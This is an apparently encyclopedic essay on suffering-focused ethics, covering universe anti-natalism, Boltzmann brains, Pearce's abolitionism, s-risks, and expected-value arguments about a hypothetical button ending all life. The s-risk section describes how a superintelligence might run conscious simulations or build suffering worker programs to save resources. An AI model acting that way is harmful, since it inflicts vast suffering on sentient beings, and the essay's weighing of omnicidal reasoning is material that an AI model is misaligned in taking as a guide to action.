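Vinding thinks the most likely way for people to affect an infinite amount of suffering is by influencing whether new universes come into existence. Some cosmologists think that new regions of space like ours keep forming naturally, and a few physicists have asked whether an advanced civilisation could create one in a laboratory. If a new universe gave rise to infinitely many others, creating it could cause more suffering than the whole future of life on Earth.

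He therefore defends "universe anti-natalism", the view that people should avoid creating new universes, or create as few as possible. This doesn't require anyone to die, and he thinks it would be easier to accept than ordinary antinatalism because people have no instinct to create universes. He expects some classical utilitarians to support it too, since most sentient life in a new universe might be animals that die soon after birth.

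The possibility also gives negative utilitarians another reason to keep civilisation going. If people could one day reduce the number of universes that form naturally, their survival might prevent more suffering than their extinction. Vinding admits that their survival could also increase suffering, because they might create universes that wouldn't otherwise have existed. All of this is speculative, since nobody has observed another universe or knows whether anyone could make or prevent one.

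He considers it much less likely that people will affect infinite suffering through a civilisation that lasts forever. He argues that if there is some risk of extinction every year, extinction eventually becomes almost certain. This is true if the yearly risk stays the same, but not if it falls quickly enough. If a civilisation's risk of extinction were 1% in its first century and halved every century after that, it would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. The stronger reason for doubt is that stars eventually burn out and expanding space leaves less and less energy to live on.

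### Brains formed by chance

Even an empty universe might not stay free of experience. The randomly moving particles in a gas could in principle all gather in one corner of a room, though nobody will ever see this happen. If a universe lasted forever and random fluctuations never stopped, particles might by chance form a working brain with false memories that would fall apart a moment later. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who studied how order can arise by chance.

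Physicists accept that random fluctuations occur, but they disagree about whether empty space in the extremely distant future would still fluctuate in the way needed to produce Boltzmann brains. One widely repeated estimate of the wait for one is 10<sup>10<sup>50</sup></sup> years, a number with about as many zeros as there are atoms in the Earth.

Many cosmologists consider a theory probably mistaken if it predicts large numbers of these brains. If such a theory were true, most minds with memories like a physicist's would be chance fluctuations, and their memories of doing experiments would be false. The physicist would then have no reason to trust the evidence for the theory.

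If such brains do form, some will presumably be in pain, and no agent could keep watch long enough to prevent it. A permanent end to suffering would then be physically impossible. But this suffering would occur whatever anyone did on Earth, so it would not affect which act leaves the least suffering.

### Could experience never end for the one who has it?

A still more speculative argument, sometimes called "big world immortality", denies that death ends anyone's experience from their own point of view:

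1. The universe is so large and varied that every possible state of a mind occurs somewhere.
2. A person is a pattern of information, so an exact copy of someone's mind is that person, wherever it is.
3. Nobody can experience not existing.
4. Whenever a person dies, a copy somewhere else has the same memories and goes on living. From the inside, that person's experience therefore never stops.

If this were right, pressing the red button wouldn't give its victims the peace efilists want for them. Each would continue as a copy somewhere else, possibly in worse conditions.

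None of this is established physics. Nobody knows whether the universe is large or varied enough, and even an infinite universe doesn't have to contain everything, just as an endless list of even numbers never includes a 7. Some versions of the argument rely on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, but this is only one of several interpretations. The claim that a distant copy of a person is the same person is philosophical, and many philosophers reject it. If a woman died after someone made a perfect copy of her, the copy would survive, but it is far from obvious that she would.

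Even if every step of the argument is correct, death on Earth removes experiences that would otherwise have occurred. If 999 of a person's 1,000 copies die, the remaining copy has the same experiences it would have had anyway, and there is much less experience in total. A negative utilitarian who counts every copy's suffering can therefore ignore the argument. The argument is a problem mainly for efilists who promise each individual a final end to suffering. It also gives nobody a reason to expect to survive something that would normally kill them.

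### Is a local or temporary end worth anything?

The premise that suffering can be ended completely and for good is false if some suffering is out of reach or if sentient life would evolve again. But someone who aims to minimise suffering doesn't need that premise, because an incomplete or temporary end could still leave less suffering than any alternative.

Suppose sentient life on Earth would otherwise last another 1.5 billion years, and that if it ended now, it would take 600 million years to evolve again. If suffering then returned to its present rate, ending life now would still prevent 40% of Earth's future suffering. There would be just as much suffering on planets beyond reach either way. The size of the universe therefore doesn't refute the argument. Under the argument, it is a reason to keep people alive only if doing so would prevent more suffering elsewhere than it allowed.

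Being unable to end all suffering matters more to people who hold that an empty world is better than any world with a tortured life in it. If beings in other galaxies are being tortured, no one on Earth can bring about an empty world. People who hold this view can then only choose between worlds with more torture and worlds with less, as everyone else does.

Relieving suffering is worthwhile even if suffering can never be ended everywhere. When a doctor relieves a patient's migraine, the patient is better off even if there are infinitely many migraines elsewhere, and the doctor doesn't have to kill anyone to do it. Hartmann thought that if the struggle against misery could never end, the world would be "a hell without an exit" and people could only resign themselves to it. He would be right if a universe without suffering were the only thing worth achieving.

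## Could suffering be ended without ending life?

Hartmann thought misery could end only if everything capable of misery stopped existing. In *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe* (The Conversation, 2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan accuses him of confusing the removal of suffering with the removal of sufferers. A dentist, for example, can end a toothache without killing the patient.

Hartmann might deny that he was confused. He believed that existence itself is misery, so that nobody could remove one and keep the other. Moynihan's charge therefore depends on the factual claim that people could remove the causes of suffering while the sufferer goes on living. If that claim is true, defenders of ending all life must show that removing those causes would not involve less suffering than ending all life, because their last premise is that no alternative would.

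### What abolition would involve

The best-known version of this alternative comes from the philosopher David Pearce, who also devised the case of the paradise with a pinprick. He calls his programme abolitionism, after the campaign against slavery, and wants to use biotechnology to phase out suffering in humans and then in other animals. Pearce (2026) rests it on three claims:

1. Suffering does nothing for an animal that some other signal, one that doesn't feel bad, couldn't do in principle.
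2. The biology behind suffering is an accident of evolution. It is written in DNA, so people can edit it.
3. Abolishing suffering is therefore both achievable and a duty.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. People may be able to edit a gene without being able to predict what else the edit will do. To show that ending suffering is a duty, and not just achievable, Pearce also needs the moral premise that ending it is worth the risks.

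An example with numbers makes the first claim easier to judge. Suppose a woman's mood ranges from −5 on her worst days to +5 on her best. Shifting the whole range up by 7 would make it run from +2 to +12. Her best and worst days would still be ten points apart, so she would still have reason to prefer a good day to a dull one. In FARSIGHT's *The Painless Future* (2024), Pearce said he would begin more modestly, by raising people's "hedonic set-point", the level that their mood tends to return to after good or bad events. He would also raise their pain thresholds, so that pain became an annoyance that still warned them of damage. Differences in pleasure would guide behaviour by themselves only much later.

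It isn't clear that a drop in pleasure could make someone act as urgently as pain does. Some people born unable to feel pain have left a hand on a hot stove until they smelled it burning. Pearce suggests an implant that would pull the hand away automatically, with a manual override. That might well work, but then the implant, not the gradient of pleasure, would be protecting the hand.

His interviewer also worried that people who had never suffered would find Shakespeare's tragedies incomprehensible. Pearce attributes most such unease to a bias in favour of whatever already exists. He asks whether we would urge aliens who had abolished suffering to bring it back. Hardly anyone would, but the question has the same weakness as the similar reversal test for the cessation button. Someone can decline to impose suffering on the aliens and still think that losing tragedy would be a loss for us.

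### How far does the science go?

Pearce's main evidence is the case of Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019) describes how, at 66, she needed no painkillers after a hand operation that normally hurts a great deal. Throughout her life, her cuts and burns had been painless and had healed quickly. She had a common variant that weakens a gene called *FAAH*, and she was missing a stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. *FAAH* makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, so her blood levels of anandamide were unusually high.

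In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues cut the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells grown in the laboratory to find out what it does. In cells that lost one of their two copies, as Cameron had, *FAAH* activity fell by about half. This is good evidence that the deletion affects the neighbouring gene, but an experiment on kidney cells can't show how the change makes a person calm or cheerful.

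Pearce calls Cameron a proof of concept and writes that she isn't impaired "by any functional or behavioural measure". Mikaeili and colleagues list mild memory deficits among her symptoms, alongside her happy disposition and low anxiety. Most people in chronic pain would probably accept such mild deficits. But her case shows only that one person can feel very little pain or anxiety and live an ordinary life, not that most people with her genes would do as well.

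No one has copied her condition with a drug either. Companies have spent twenty years developing compounds that block the enzyme, but as of 2023 none had reached clinical use. In one trial, a compound caused a fatal brain syndrome, which researchers later traced to the compound's effects on targets other than the enzyme.

Most people's moods don't depend on one or two genes. Studies of large populations have found hundreds of variants linked to well-being, anxiety and chronic pain, each with a tiny effect. Pearce admits that changing dozens or hundreds of them at once in an embryo is beyond current technology. (He also reports that researchers had animals with genetically raised set-points under observation in 2025. He cites no study, so the claim can't carry much weight.)

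His timetable allows for this. Until about 2035 he wants better drugs and screening of IVF embryos for variants linked to well-being. From 2035 to 2060, scientists would watch edited animals for two or three generations and begin cautious pilot studies in human embryos. Wild animals would mostly have to wait until after 2060. So present science supports trying to relieve a good deal of pain and depression, but it gives no particular reason to expect anyone to abolish suffering on this schedule, or ever.

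### Wild animals again

For large mammals, Pearce proposes contraceptive vaccines that would keep herds small enough to avoid starvation. For species whose young mostly die soon after birth, he proposes reducing fertility with gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow. He only wants to investigate raising the set-points of wild animals.

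This part of the plan doesn't fit Moynihan's distinction well. A gene drive that leaves a million fewer fish to hatch and starve prevents suffering by preventing the fish from existing, not by curing any fish of it. An efilist would do the same, though on a larger scale and without ruling out killing. Pearce can say that he wants fewer fish rather than none. But for the animals that account for most of the suffering on Earth, his view differs from efilism only in degree in practice, at least until someone learns how to make those animals' lives pleasant.

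In remarks for Treehugger, Pearce called his hopes for the living world "clearly speculative" but said the doubt was about whether society would accept them, not whether they were technically feasible. In his more cautious 2026 text, he says the project needs more sophisticated ecological models than any that exist. That assessment seems fairer, since nobody can yet predict what would happen to a lake if its most numerous fish bred half as fast, and changes across a continent would be even harder to predict.

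### The minimiser's reply

In the earlier example, letting life continue led to 200 units of suffering and successfully ending all life led to 5. Suppose abolition worked almost perfectly and left 20. A strong negative utilitarian should still prefer ending all life, provided it was certain to work, because only a world that stays empty of life carries no risk of suffering.

Moynihan's distinction between suffering and sufferers doesn't resolve this, because a minimiser can accept it and still point out that removing the sufferers leaves 15 fewer units of suffering.

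But an attempt to end life would now need to be much more certain to succeed. If a failed attempt still leads to 10,000 units, the highest chance of failure a minimiser could accept drops from about 1.95% to 15 ÷ 9,995, or about 0.15%.

Abolition can fail too. A treatment might stop working after a few generations, or most people might refuse it. If failure simply left the world as it is, at 200 units, the comparison would look like this:

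| Chance that abolition fails | Expected suffering from trying abolition | Chance of failure above which trying to end life is worse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 38 | 0.33% |
| 50% | 110 | 1.05% |
| 100% | 200 | 1.95% |

Even a 50% chance of abolition roughly halves the risk that a minimiser could accept. The table favours abolition in one respect, because it doesn't account for the possibility that a failed attempt could make things worse. For example, an edit that made people cheerful but careless might cause more injuries than it prevented. But people who survived a failed attempt could try again.

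The limit also depends on how long life would otherwise last. If life would otherwise last a hundred times longer, and abolition left a hundred times as much residual suffering (2,000 units), the limit would rise to about 6.7%. That is much higher than 0.15%, but only a tenth of the 67% limit when the alternative was to do nothing. If all 20 units of suffering occurred during the change itself, with none afterwards, the limit would fall to about 0.05%.

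Abolition makes a bigger difference to people who also value happiness. Ending life is better than letting it continue for anyone who gives suffering more than about 5.13 times the weight of happiness. But if abolition keeps the 1,000 units of happiness and leaves 20 of suffering, ending life prevents only 15 more units of suffering. It is then better than abolition only for someone who gives suffering more than about 67 times the weight of happiness. Many people who think suffering matters more than happiness would give it a much lower weight than that.

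### Risks worse than extinction

Pearce warns that a civilisation would achieve nothing by abolishing suffering in animals while creating it in machines. Researchers who give priority to suffering have mostly worked on s-risks, which include possibilities like this. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) limits the term to risks of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far.

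Suffering on an astronomical scale doesn't require most lives to be bad. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a billion of those lived in agony, that would be 10<sup>16</sup> minds, more than a million times the number of people now alive. A classical utilitarian might still accept such a world for the sake of the happy majority. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish astronomical suffering from a "net suffering outcome", in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and from a still worse outcome in which they do so over the whole of history.

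They think a superintelligence could cause such outcomes or prevent them. Pain seems to have evolved because it is a simple way of steering behaviour, so a machine indifferent to suffering might build worker programs that feel pain, if that took the fewest resources. It might also run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, experiment on them and delete them. Even a machine with good intentions might cause suffering. By one estimate, every second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. A classical utilitarian machine that believed this might use suffering workers because designing painless ones would take too long.

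But things could go badly even without a superintelligence. Suppose copies of human brains ran the economy, and anxious minds were more productive than contented ones. Firms that preferred contented workers would lose to those that didn't, and the economy might fill with anxious workers even though nobody wanted that. A superintelligence with no competitors could stop this, which is what Sotala and Gloor mean by a cure.

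They take some objections seriously. The writer they cite as West argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people farm animals cruelly because it is cheap, and will stop when meat grown from cells is cheaper. Shulman, whom they also discuss, thinks that if civilisations devoted some of their resources to producing pleasure or pain as efficiently as possible, even a slight preference for pleasure could make total happiness larger than total suffering. This won't reassure anyone who thinks that no amount of pleasure makes up for agony. More basically, nobody knows which programs could suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, suffering machines might be rare.

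### Why not work on extinction instead?

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an s-risk that would cause 1 million units of suffering. The expected suffering is 10,000 units, and lowering the chance to 0.9% would reduce that by 1,000, about five times what ending life prevented in the original example. A small group could hope to contribute to that reduction, perhaps by studying which AI designs are least likely to produce suffering.

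For a strict minimiser, a guaranteed end to all life would prevent the whole 10,000. S-risks make the red button more attractive to someone who has one, so they can't be why these researchers don't pursue extinction. Their reasons include objections to any attempt, such as the risk of war and the discredit that violence would bring. They may also be wrong about ethics, whereas most people already agree that vast amounts of torture would be bad. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that lowers the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without raising the other, so that people who disagree about which is worse can both support it.

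Gloor ended his 2017 reply to Metzinger with three criteria for a future that people who care about suffering could work towards:

1. It is cooperative, with the broadest possible support.
2. It contains comparatively little suffering.
3. The plans for reaching it have safeguards against catastrophic failure.

Gloor thinks the first "most probably rules out" an end to all births, since so many people would oppose it. It does allow Metzinger's Scenario 2, in which technology frees people from suffering, as long as the result looks good to people with many different values. The word "comparatively" in the second is deliberate, because the sensible comparison is with the other futures that might realistically happen. If some people's utopia includes rock climbing, with its moments of fear and its aching muscles, Gloor thinks objecting would be very uncooperative. He compares the objector to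 a child who narrowly escapes injury in a car crash and complains the next day about the colour of the replacement car.

He suspects that most of the benefit may come from the third criterion, because attempts at utopia can be fragile. A plan with a 90% chance of leaving 20 units of suffering and a 10% chance of leaving 100,000 has an expected total of 10,018. A plan certain to leave 150 units is far better, even though it falls short of utopia.

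A strong negative utilitarian can accept these criteria only as a bargain, for as long as they need other people's support.

### Does preventing extinction reduce suffering?

If humanity's survival could lead either to Pearce's paradise or to an s-risk, it isn't obvious whether people who want less suffering should help prevent extinction. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that preventing extinction does more good than harm in expectation. They expect our descendants to be better informed than we are, to broadly share the values we would hold on reflection, and to have the technology to act on those values. For people who care mainly about suffering, they add that another species might settle space and behave worse, and that humans might relieve suffering on other worlds.

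Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the answer depends on one's values. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world where everyone is extremely happy is worse than one where a great many people do nothing but suffer, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks it is a good reason to take seriously the view that nothing makes up for extreme suffering. If that view is right, even a mostly happy future is probably bad.

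Pilz and colleagues include a similar argument by Aaron Bergman. He imagines a perfectly rational agent who cares only about its own pleasure and pain. He thinks even this agent would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, no matter how much pleasure it was offered in return. Someone who thinks the agent would accept for enough pleasure has no reason to agree with him. Pilz's optimism depends on pleasure being able to outweigh suffering in this way. He expects the very best and very worst futures to determine the total, and thinks people are much more likely to build an AI that deliberately creates value than one that deliberately creates the opposite. This argument is reasonable for a classical utilitarian, but it doesn't help if the happiness in the best futures can't make up for the agony in the others.

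DiGiovanni also has an argument for people who don't give priority to suffering. Many of them think a good life needs several things together, such as love, knowledge and real achievement, so a future lacking any one of them would be worth little, while pain can be terrible without any such combination. If this makes good futures much harder to produce than bad ones, the average future may be worse than it first appears.

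Whether human survival would reduce suffering by keeping another species from settling space depends on how likely that species is to replace us and how much worse it would be. Suppose human settlement of space would cause 100 units of suffering, and there is a 25% chance that another species would settle it if humans died out. Human survival would reduce the expected total only if that species would cause more than 400 units. In general, it must be worse than humans by a factor of more than 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that it takes our place. DiGiovanni adds that a species arriving millions of years later could reach less of the universe, which raises the required factor. The value of p is unknown, and there is no other known spacefaring species to compare with ours.

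Estimates of how much suffering humans might relieve elsewhere are just as fragile. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that our descendants would put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks 10 times is the most anyone should assume, partly because well-meaning people may want to spread life, which would spread suffering too. Changing only that number reverses the result, so that human survival adds more suffering than it relieves. The estimates also depend on wild animals, because even a one-in-a-million chance that people will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife adds, on average, another Earth's worth of wildlife.

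DiGiovanni doesn't favour extinction, and he opposes anything that would deliberately make it more likely. He argues only that preventing it needn't be the priority. He would rather people tried to improve the future in case humanity survives. For instance, someone who learns how to build machines that can't suffer will have helped if it does, and at worst will have wasted their time if it doesn't.
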